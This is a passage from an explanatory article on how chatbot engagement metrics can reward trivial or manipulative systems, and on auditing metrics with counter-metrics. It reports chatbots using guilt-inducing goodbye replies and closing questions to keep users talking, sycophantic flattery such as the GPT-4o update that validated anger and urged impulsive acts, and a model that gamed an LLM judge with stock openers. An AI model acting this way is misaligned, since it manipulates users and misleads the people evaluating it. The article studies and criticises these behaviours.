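At that point in the conversation Jessie was a trivial system, because everyone in a group got the same sentence whatever they had talked about. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies in a short exchange with an invented app. They rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app and to criticise it to others. (The control reply in that experiment was a more neutral "Okay. That's all for now".)

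| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds before leaving | Further messages | Intention to quit the app | Intention to criticise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 16 | 0.2 | 46 | 35 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.6 | 43 | 36 |
| Restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 | 67 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.5 | 60 | 52 |
| Premature exit | 43 | 1.0 | 48 | 39 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.9 | 70 | 62 |

All five replies kept people significantly longer than the control. Enjoyment did not explain the effect. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply made participants more curious but didn't make them expect more fun from continuing. That reply worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15. The other replies worked partly by making people angry enough to answer back. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept writing, and in about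 three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving, in messages that an engagement metric would count.

The paper reports up to 14 times more engagement after the goodbye, but the baseline was close to zero. The most effective reply added 82 seconds to a 15-minute chat, or about 9%. In three sets of real conversations, the researchers found explicit goodbyes in only 12% to 23%. If the effect carried over to real conversations, the reply would lengthen the average one by perhaps 1% to 2%. Few users would notice the increase, but a company with millions of users would probably detect it in an A/B test and might well keep the change.

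The measured backlash would not necessarily deter the company. The needy and coercive replies made people want to quit the app, but the "one more thing" reply kept people longest and had no detectable effect on their intention to quit or criticise. Readers did rate it as more manipulative than the control, so asking directly about manipulation would have revealed a problem that did not show up in the question about quitting. However, these people had read the reply only once, and someone who gets it every night for a month may come to resent it.

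### Closing questions and other hooks

Ending every reply with a question is another tactic that works on any topic. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of AI companion users, reported that their companions did this constantly. When one man told his companion that her words had made him feel better, the conversation might have ended there, but she asked him to describe the feeling. Such accounts show that companions use the tactic, but not how much longer it keeps people talking.

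*Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy* (2025) provides the closest experimental evidence, an A/B test of a shopping assistant on real customers. The new version was designed to learn more about what a shopper wanted instead of pushing items for sale. Conversations grew longer, and the developers counted this as an improvement because they measured success by rounds per session. They did not expect the change to affect sales directly. The extra questions may have led to better recommendations, but rounds per session would also have risen if the questions had only delayed the recommendations.

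Researchers have started to test for these habits. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI, instructs an LLM judge to look for tactics that extend a conversation or encourage a return visit beyond what the user asked for, such as cliffhangers, unfinished topics left for next time, and attempts to make the user feel guilty for being away. The judge takes into account whether the user asked for a chatty companion, since a user who did may welcome sentences that would otherwise count as such tactics.

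In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) classify designs that steer users against their own interests. 404 Media quotes their view that such designs can affect even people who are fully aware they are talking to an AI. The goodbye experiments support this, because participants knew Jessie was an AI and many still replied politely to avoid seeming rude.

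Some of the strongest associations with long conversations are in the chat logs of people who were harmed by talking to chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. The romance may not have caused the extra length, since people who are already absorbed in a chatbot may be more likely to become romantic. But a company that ranked conversations by length would find many romantic conversations near the top.

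### Agreement as a nearly trivial strategy

A chatbot that habitually agrees with its users, a fault known as sycophancy, gives a constant verdict. If two flatmates separately describe the same quarrel and the chatbot tells each that they are right, its verdict contains no information about the quarrel. As with ELIZA, the user's own words fill the gaps in a fixed pattern. Such a chatbot is still not a trivial system in the strict sense, because it has to read an opinion to endorse it.

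Users tend to reward sycophancy. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated themselves 13% more likely to use a model again for similar questions if it had been sycophantic. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic AI received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say their choice had given the most useful advice.

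Agreement does not seem to lengthen conversations. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an objective AI, an ordinary one and two that were sycophantic to different degrees. Participants gave the objective AI a lower average rating for respect than the most sycophantic one (3.66 against 4.47), but exchanged about as many messages with it (3.57 against 3.28). These results would give a company a reason to make its chatbot more agreeable if it tracked ratings, but not if it tracked only turns per session. A team that optimised for both ratings and length would have a reason to use flattery for the first and closing questions for the second.

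### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. It began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

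OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other changes were meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In OpenAI's usual tests, the update did well on offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports, based on four employees' accounts, that the version known internally as HH stood out among several candidates because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

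After talking to the model, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also found HH too eager to validate users and to keep the conversation going, and staff opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI's launch process didn't include a test for sycophancy, so the testers had no measurement to compare with the A/B results. The company launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

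An A/B test only compares a new version with the one it would replace, so even a perfect test would not reveal a fault that both versions share. After withdrawing HH, OpenAI went back to GG, a version from March. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them.

The complaints that led to the withdrawal came from the most vocal users, so they are not proof that most users disliked HH. The testers in the A/B experiment may have been typical in enjoying it. The better argument against the update is its behavior, such as encouraging impulsive decisions, which would be a fault even in a model that everyone liked.

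OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its launch reviews. It also committed to treating behavioural problems, including those of personality and reliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had promised to change the model's training and standing instructions to steer it away from sycophancy.

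In February 2026, when OpenAI was about to retire GPT-4o, Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose the model every day, and that many were protesting. They found its replacement cold. Their daily use is strong evidence of attachment, but it can't show by itself whether GPT-4o was good for them.

### The case for counting return visits

OpenAI's spokesperson told the New York Times that the company pays attention to whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". This is a reasonable argument. Politeness or curiosity can draw a person into a few more messages, but someone who comes back the next week has chosen to do so after having time to find out whether the advice worked. Chai's experiment and Zo's records both suggest that return visits measure something different from session length. A bot that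 only asked "Can you tell me more?" would probably lose nearly all its users within days.

People also return to things that are good for them. De Freitas told Tech Policy Press that we go back repeatedly to a good friend as well as to someone needy or abusive.

Not everyone who tries a companion chatbot keeps using it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either a companion chatbot or word games as a daily task. Four weeks after the study ended, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. In the chatbot group, 14 had used the chatbot again and six were still using it. In the word game group, 40 had gone on playing and 26 were still playing. The result also shows that return visits are a limited measure of help, because about four times as many people were still playing word games as were still using the chatbot, and few people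 would conclude that the games had helped four times as many people.

The GPT-4o update is a more serious problem for this argument, because the updated version, HH, won on daily returns as well as ratings. OpenAI has not said how long the A/B test lasted, and users might have tired of the flattery within a month or two. If so, return visits would be a sound measure only if tracked for longer than the company was willing to wait.

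### What users think after four weeks

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal calculations of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". At one extreme it joked, claimed feelings and took a personal interest in the user, and at the other it was cold and formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings and had them talk with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

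| Measure | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, first session | 11 points higher out of 100 |
| How engaging the AI was, 20th session | 4 points higher |
| How helpful the AI was, all sessions | no significant difference (0.2 points) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points higher |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 6 points higher |
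| Emotional and social health after four weeks | no significant difference |

A company that compared the friendly and formal models after one session would have found a clear advantage for the friendly ones. Most of that advantage had gone by the end of the month, because people had grown a little tired of the friendly models and had warmed to the formal ones. From the start, people had judged the two kinds about equally helpful. Yet those with friendly models were sadder when conversations ended and keener to have an AI companion in future.

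Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" diverging from "liking". Over the month, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that giving 23 people a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one would produce this pattern in one more person. Return visits would presumably follow wanting, so a company could see steady or rising use from people whose opinion of the product was falling. For most participants, though, wanting and liking moved together. Both rose in 45% and both fell in 18%, so for these participants a count of visits would have been a reasonable guide to liking.

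The trial's scheduled sessions left an important gap, because the researchers could not observe who would have come back unprompted. They relied on reported feelings, stated intentions and one small test of behaviour, in which 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI. A month is also short for detecting changes in mental health.

Observational studies suggest something similar but can't establish cause. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that people who used chatbots intensively for social purposes tended to still be doing so at a follow-up survey, and that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being. OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so heavy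 use could be a result of their difficulties. Either way, time spent with a chatbot is a poor indicator that users are doing well.

Ratings can reflect a user's second thoughts about a conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) compared thumbs-up rates for conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, in which the AI might weaken a person's ability to judge or act for themselves. The rate was lower when the conversation contained signs that the AI had already distorted the user's value judgements or actions. The researchers attribute this to the regret that users often expressed in those conversations. But someone who regrets the advice a month later is unlikely to change a thumbs-up.

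### Company targets and legal limits

OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model, which was less likely to validate users. It has also added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. But return visits remained a target. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year, which either a more helpful chatbot or a more flattering one could achieve.

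The law restricts some engagement tactics but leaves companies free to choose their metrics. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An extra 82 seconds of chat is very unlikely to count as significant harm, but months of dependence might. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires companion chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Most of the conversations in these studies ended long before a three-hour reminder would have appeared.

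## How to audit a metric and choose counter-metrics

A metric audit is a planned check of whether a metric moves with the intended outcome. With trivial systems, it can go in this order:

1. Write down the intended outcome and how somebody will establish it.
2. List the trivial systems that might score well on the metric.
3. Score them on old logs, with simulated users or in a small trial, and take the best result as the floor score.
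4. Rescale the real system's score so that the floor is zero.
5. Choose a counter-metric that the winning trivial system fails, then look for a trivial system that does well on both.

### Stating the intended outcome

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and made eight recommendations. The first is to define precisely what is being measured, state what the definition leaves out, and measure its parts separately. When a term is disputed, they suggest also saying what does not count. Of the benchmarks they reviewed, 78% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

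"Helping customers" is too vague to audit. A usable definition for a support bot might be that, a week later, the customer says the problem is solved and has not contacted the company about it again through any channel. Silence, a polite "OK thanks" and a closed window do not count as confirmation. Requests that the company's rules forbid need their own category, because the best any bot can do with them is give a correct explanation.

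The definition also determines whose cases to check. Bean and colleagues found that 27% of benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever data was easiest to get. In customer service, the easiest cases to get are those that staff handled, so a convenience sample leaves out everyone the bot deflected.

### Trivial systems to try

| Trivial system | Metrics on which it might do well |
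|---|---|
| One fixed reply, such as "Please see our help pages" | deflection, containment, resolution inferred from silence |
| Silence | error rates, tasks where the right result is no change |
| A constant question, such as "Can you tell me more?" | turns per session, minutes of use |
| A constant refusal | counts of harmful answers or broken rules |
| Real replies shuffled between conversations | ratings of fluency, politeness or detail |
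| Immediate transfer to a human | satisfaction and resolution, if these include the work of staff |

To shuffle replies, the tester randomly moves each of the real bot's replies to another conversation, keeping opening replies at the start. A customer who asks about a refund might then get a well-written answer about delivery times. The replies keep their length, tone and vocabulary, so any score they still get comes from those features. A harder version shuffles only within a topic, so that one refund question gets the answer to another. If the score hardly falls, either the metric doesn't measure whether an answer fits the particular customer, or general answers are good enough for that topic.

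Trying only one trivial system can set the floor too low. Zhu and colleagues found that the agent that recites the whole database passed 40% of τ-bench's airline tasks, while the idle agent passed 38%. With a 40% floor, the Mistral model's airline skill score would fall from 0.03 to zero.

In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues ask benchmark designers to publish the results of trivial agents. Nine of the ten benchmarks they assessed lacked these results. They credited the tenth, a test of general assistants called GAIA, for reporting a search engine's score. That is a useful baseline, but a search engine responds to the question, so it could score well above a system that ignores the question.

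### What old logs can and cannot provide

Old logs are enough to audit a metric that depends only on what the system wrote. For an LLM judge, for example, a tester can replace every reply in a thousand old conversations with the fixed reply and rerun the judge on them. The customer's opening message is also safe to reuse, because the customer wrote it before seeing any reply.

If a tester replaces a bot's reply in a logged conversation, the later messages don't show how the customer would have responded to the new reply. Suppose a customer asks for a refund, the bot asks for the order number, and the customer types it in. If the tester swaps the bot's question for "Please see our help pages", the log still has an order number as the next message, although nothing in the edited conversation asks for one. A real customer might have repeated the request, demanded to speak to a person or left.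 Turns per session, deflection and repeat contact all depend on which of these the customer would have done.

Researchers who edit recorded conversations face the same limit. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes a model's past replies while keeping the user's messages, and notes that the results do not capture how users might have adapted. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of benchmarks with scripted users, where the history is fixed before the tested model answers. Users often adapt, and according to *PersonaForge* (2026), they explicitly pointed out an error in 38.7% of the longer sessions it analysed. A script can't include replies to errors that a new system has yet to make.

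Statisticians have a partial way around this, called off-policy evaluation. *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* (2021) applies the idea to chatbots, because live testing with people is expensive. In its simplest form, the method gives each logged conversation a weight:

weight = probability that the new system would give the logged replies ÷ probability that the old system gave them

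The estimate for the new system is the average of weight × outcome. If the old bot never sent the help-pages reply, the top of the fraction is zero in every logged conversation, so the estimate is zero however good the reply would have been. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) explains that such weights cannot be used to estimate the value of an action the old system had no chance of taking, and that existing methods fail badly when the old system involved no randomness. Its method instead uses the randomness in what users click, which suits ranked lists better than conversations.

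Some randomness in the old bot would not help much either. If it had sent the help-pages reply at random 2% of the time, only eight conversations per million would have three such replies in a row.

### Simulated users

A language model that plays the customer can react to replies no real customer has seen. τ-bench works this way. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checked how realistic such simulated customers are by comparing 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. The people and the simulators all faced the same agent.

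| | People | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |
| Tasks in which the agent succeeded | 63.6% | up to 77.8% |

The simulated customers also volunteered more information at the start and blamed the agent less. GPT-5.1 gave the agent higher ratings than people did for how natural it seemed and whether they would use it again, but slightly lower ratings for whether it had completed the task.

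These faults probably matter more for a trivial system than for a real one. The number of turns in a conversation with "Can you tell me more?" depends almost entirely on when users lose patience, and a simulated customer who never loses patience might keep answering until the test's turn limit. That would set the floor far too high and make the real assistant look worse than it is. A simulation that ends with the conversation also can't show which customers would phone the next day.

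Results also vary with the simulator. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an agent's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks changed by up to nine points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers overstated agents' success on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. They were least accurate in representing speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a company with many such customers has more reason to check the results with people.

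Telling a simulator to act more like a person does not reliably make it do so. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini such instructions, some of its habits moved closer to those of people, but its overall resemblance to them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, one model reads the assistant's reply, fixed rules decide whether the simulated user corrects it, adds a fact or moves on, and another model writes the user's message. Different assistants that make the same mistake should then get the same reaction, though it may not be the reaction a person would have.

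Researchers have proposed several ways to score user simulators for realism, and these scores need auditing too. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users ten faults, such as approving broken work, pursuing the wrong goal or favouring one agent, and checked whether each score fell. Methods from four earlier studies caught six, six, five and none of the faults. All four missed the favouritism, even though it changed how the agents ranked. Their own new measures caught all ten, but they designed these after seeing where the earlier methods failed, which made the test easier to pass.

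Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people. A tester could likewise use simulators to narrow a dozen trivial systems to two or three, then test those with people to set the floor.

### A small trial with consent

A company should not give a useless bot to customers with real problems without telling them. It can recruit volunteers, give each one a problem with a known solution, warn them that some bots may not help, and offer help from a human at the end. The trial can be small because the differences between bots are large. If the useful bot solves 50% of problems and the help-pages bot solves 5%, the gap in a trial with 30 people per bot would be about four and a half standard errors.

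Volunteers have less at stake than customers, and paid volunteers may be more patient. A trial with volunteers therefore measures resolution more reliably than it measures turns or deflection.

### From floor score to skill score

The best trivial result becomes the floor in the skill-score formula. This floor may be too low, because nobody has thought of the best trivial system, or too high, because the best of several noisy results is partly luck. For example, if five trivial systems would each solve 5% of problems in the long run, and a tester tries each on 100 people, the best of the five will score about 7.5% on average. Retesting that system on new people removes this upward bias.

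The top of the scale needs checking as well. Zhu and colleagues recommend testing with an "oracle solver", a program that already has the answers and should therefore get full marks. For deflection, the equivalent is an ideal bot. Suppose 200 of the thousand customers have problems that only staff are allowed to handle. An ideal bot passes these on and solves the other 800, so its deflection rate is 80%. The trivial help-pages bot scores higher, at 100%.

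Faulty tasks, like some in τ-bench's airline set, can also make a perfect score impossible. To find them, Kirgis and colleagues began with the tasks that almost every agent failed and those that more capable agents failed more often than less capable ones.

For turns per session, which has no perfect score, a company can report the real system's figure and the floor side by side.

### Paired indicators and guardrails

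The idea of pairing metrics is older than online experiments. Andrew Grove, then president of Intel, recommended it in *High Output Management* (1983). He reasoned that people direct their effort at whatever a manager measures, and may overdo it. A manager who watches only stock levels will get low stocks and soon shortages, so the manager should count shortages too. Grove also pairs the number of invoices a clerk processes with the number of errors, and the floor area that cleaners cover with a manager's rating of how clean the building is. In each pair, the easiest way to improve the first measure makes the second one worse.

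Companies that run A/B tests call such partners guardrails. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe the rules that Spotify uses to decide whether to release a change. They distinguish four kinds of metric, which a support team could fill in like this:

- Success metrics have to improve. For a support bot, deflection might be one.
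- Guardrail metrics must not get worse by more than a stated margin. The resolution rate from a follow-up survey belongs here.
- Deterioration metrics raise an alarm if they get significantly worse. Spotify includes its success and guardrail metrics here too, in case they move the wrong way.
- Quality metrics check the experiment itself, for instance that the two groups are the planned size.

An alarm goes off only if the data show harm, so it is unlikely to go off when an experiment collects very little data. A guardrail instead requires evidence that any harm is smaller than a set margin (a "non-inferiority test"), so an experiment with too little data fails.

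This means guardrails need a lot of data. If about half of customers get their problem solved, a margin of five points requires roughly 1,240 survey replies per group, and a margin of two points requires about 7,700. These figures assume a 5% risk of passing a bot that is worse by the full margin and an 80% chance of passing one that is no worse. A harmless change that has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent guardrails would pass all five only about one time in three. Schultzberg and colleagues show that a company that adds guardrails needs more data for each one, but doesn't need to make the individual tests stricter, because a change has to pass all of them.

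### Partners for the common metrics

| Metric | Trivial system that does well | Partner it fails | How someone could game the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per session | "Can you tell me more?" | share of users who say later that they got what they came for | survey only those who end the chat normally |
| Return visits | a fixed daily notification | regular users' opinion of the product after a month | survey only those who still use it |
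| Deflection or containment | "Please see our help pages" | repeat contact within seven days, by any channel | hide the phone number, or log the second contact as a new problem |
| Resolution inferred from silence | a fixed reply, then "Did that answer your question?" | follow-up survey of customers who went silent | ask before they have tried the advice |
| Resolution according to an LLM judge | a reply built to fool the judge | staff check a random sample against account records | let the bot's own team pick the sample |
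| Share of answers that are harmful | a constant refusal | share of harmless requests refused | give vague answers instead of refusing |

In the example of a thousand customers, the useful bot deflects 700, of whom 200 give up with their problem unsolved. If 60% of those 200 come back within a week, repeat contact among deflected customers is 120 ÷ 700, or 17%. The help-pages bot deflects all thousand and leaves 950 with their problem unsolved. If 60% of them also return, repeat contact is 570 ÷ 1,000, or 57%. The useful bot therefore ranks higher on repeat contact, although the help-pages bot ranked higher on deflection.

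But the help-pages bot would probably have a lower return rate, because people who got a useless answer have little reason to ask the same bot again. If only 18% of its customers with unsolved problems came back, its repeat-contact rate would also be 17%, and at any lower return rate it would look like the better bot. A company can also lower repeat contact deliberately by making itself harder to reach.

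A counter-metric that covers too few channels can miss contacts that move elsewhere. Dmitriev and Wu warn about teams that celebrate more clicks on their own part of a page when, most of the time, users are clicking less on the rest. Similarly, a customer whom the chatbot turns away may phone, email or complain in public, so a chatbot's counter-metric has to cover all the channels.

The last step of the audit is to look for a trivial system that does well on both metrics. Immediate transfer to a human would beat any bot on repeat contact if staff solve most problems, but its deflection rate is zero. The help-pages bot has a high deflection rate but does badly on repeat contact. None of the trivial systems listed earlier should do well on both deflection and resolution, so they are a reasonable pair of metrics.

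### Why a weighted sum can still prefer the trivial system

Managers often want one number, so they may be tempted to add the two metrics together. For example, a company might give deflection a weight of 0.7 and resolution a weight of 0.3.

| | Deflection | Resolution | 0.7 × deflection + 0.3 × resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful bot | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.640 |
| Help-pages bot | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.715 |
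| Bot that solves all 700 problems it keeps | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.700 |

The help-pages bot scores highest, even though the sum includes the metric meant to expose it. Worse, as the third row shows, a bot that passes 300 customers to staff can't outscore the help-pages bot with these weights, even if it solves every other problem perfectly.

The useful bot scores higher only if the weight on deflection is below 0.6. A company could choose such a weight, but only if it already knew about the trivial bot, and a different trivial bot might require a different weight. The problem is that a sum lets a large gain on one metric offset almost any loss on the other. Similarly, when Zhou, Hsu and colleagues told simulated users to accept broken work, some of the combined scores for those users went up.

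A minimum avoids this problem. If the company requires a resolution rate of at least 40%, it rejects the help-pages bot whatever its deflection rate, and can then choose among the remaining bots by deflection or cost. Schultzberg and colleagues prefer explicit rules like this to a single combined criterion. They argue that a good combined criterion requires long research and broad agreement within a company, that a complicated one is hard to interpret, and that such criteria usually leave out some things that must not get worse.

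A minimum gives a team no reason to exceed it. If every bot solves between 41% and 60%, they all count as equal on resolution under the rule, so the company should publish the resolution rate, not just whether a bot passed. If it insists on a weighted sum, it can at least audit the sum like any other metric. With the help-pages bot as the floor, the useful bot's skill score is (0.640 − 0.715) ÷ (1 − 0.715), or −0.26.

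### Asking customers

Resolution rates are only as good as the method for deciding what counts as solved, and the most direct method is to ask a random sample of customers a few days later. The number of replies needed for a given margin of error is

replies = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ margin²

where *p* is the share who say yes. The worst case is *p* = 0.5, which gives 385 replies for a margin of five percentage points, however many customers the company has. Two bots with 385 replies each can be compared to within about seven points. The gap between 50% and 5% needs far fewer replies than that, but a typical update to a bot probably changes resolution by much less than seven points.

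The sample has to come from everyone who contacted the company, including people who dealt only with the bot. The Social Security Administration's survey left those callers out.

Non-response is usually a bigger problem than sample size. Suppose a company writes to 1,000 deflected customers, 385 reply, and 270 of those (70%) say their problem is solved. If none of the 615 who didn't reply had their problem solved, the true rate is 27%, and if all of them did, it is 89%. Writing to 100,000 customers and getting 38,500 replies would shrink the margin of error to half a point, but this range would be just as wide.

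The company can correct for this by phoning a random sample of the people who did not reply. If it calls 100, reaches 80, and 40 of those say the problem is solved, the best estimate for non-respondents is 50%. The combined estimate is 0.385 × 70% + 0.615 × 50%, or about 58%, which is 12 points below the survey result. Because 20 people could not be reached, the true figure could be anywhere from 52% to 64%, before allowing for sampling error. The company can also compare repeat contacts, which it records for everybody. If people who ignored the survey come back twice as often as those who answered it, the survey probably overstates how many problems were solved.

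The question's wording and timing can also bias the result. If asked "How did our assistant do today?", people may judge the bot's politeness. "You contacted us on Monday about a refund. Is that now settled?" is about the outcome, and customers can answer it only once they have had time to find out.

### A comparison group sent straight to humans

To find out what would have happened without the bot, which a survey can't measure, a company can pick a small share of customers at random and connect them directly to staff. Unlike a degradation test, this doesn't deliberately give anyone worse service, as long as the queue for staff is short.

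The table continues the example under three assumptions: staff solve every problem they handle, 60% of the customers whose problems a bot leaves unsolved come back within a week, and everyone who comes back reaches staff, by phone if necessary.

| Per thousand customers | Straight to staff | Useful bot | Help-pages bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts that the log counts as deflected | 0 | 700 | 1,000 |
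| Contacts that staff handle within a week | 1,000 | 420 | 570 |
| Staff contacts saved | 0 | 580 | 430 |
| Problems solved within a week | 1,000 | 920 | 620 |

Despite its perfect deflection rate, the help-pages bot saves less work than the useful bot when both are measured against the comparison group, so even a manager who cared only about cost would choose the useful bot. But if fewer than 40% of people returned, the help-pages bot would save more staff contacts, because more of its customers would have given up for good. The last row is included to detect this.

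The company has to assign customers, rather than individual contacts, to groups. Otherwise somebody whom the bot failed on Monday might land in the comparison group on Tuesday, and the company would count the extra work for staff against the wrong group. At $5 to $10 a call, sending 1,000 customers to staff costs a modest $5,000 to $10,000, part of which the company would have spent anyway.

### Does a metric only need to rank systems that someone would deploy?

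No company would run a support line on a single canned sentence, so a defender of deflection could dismiss its failure on the help-pages bot as a curiosity. The purpose of a metric is to rank the candidates a company is actually considering in the right order.

This is a good objection, and in some conditions it is correct. Everyone a bot deflects has either had the problem solved or given up, so

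deflection rate = share solved by the bot + share who gave up

The useful bot's 70% deflection rate consists of 50% of users whose problems were resolved and 20% who gave up. The help-pages bot's 100% consists of 5% resolved and 95% who gave up. Deflection ranks two bots correctly on resolution if about the same share of users give up with each. For example, if two bots have the same button for reaching a person and differ only in that one has more up-to-date help articles, a rise in deflection from 70% to 74% with the newer articles is probably due to better answers. A team doesn't need to survey users after every such change if it has checked that the share who give up stayed about the same after past changes.

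Optimisation weakens the argument because it changes which bots are being considered. Suppose a team tries 100 versions of a bot and keeps the one with the highest deflection rate. Between versions, the share of problems solved has a standard deviation of 5 points, and the share of people who give up varies independently with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If both follow a bell curve, the winner will deflect about 13 points more than the average version, and about 12 of those points will be solved problems. The two standard deviations might swap once the team has made the easy improvements to its answers and starts experimenting with where to put the transfer button. The winner would still deflect about 13 points more than average, but about 12 of those points would be people who gave up, and the team couldn't tell the two cases apart from the deflection rate alone.

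Pressure to cut costs makes the second case more likely. To solve another ten problems in a thousand, the company needs better articles, access to customers' accounts and testing, but it can lose another ten customers just by adding one more menu before the transfer button. This happens even if nobody intends it, as long as the company tries the cheap changes first and keeps whatever raises the number.

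Training can turn a real system into a trivial one, as happened with the model that learned to answer with openers such as "Thought process:". Before training, no one would have proposed deploying such a model, and it would have been reasonable to say that the judge only needed to rank serious answers.

Serious candidates can also have the same score but differ in something the company cares about. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 airline tasks in which the simulated customer pushes for an exception to the rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same reliability on the benchmark, but customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into an improper refund, credit or upgrade roughly four times as often. They also answer a version of the objection that a success counts however the agent achieves it. They argue that a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will behave once deployed, and a success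 that depends on a quirk of the test may not recur if the environment changes slightly.

The objection therefore holds when the bots are similar, nobody is pushing hard to raise the score, and an outcome check is recent enough to cover those bots. If the company changes how customers reach staff, who sees the bot or what the team earns a bonus for, those conditions no longer hold, and the company has reason to run the survey again before trusting the next rise in deflection.
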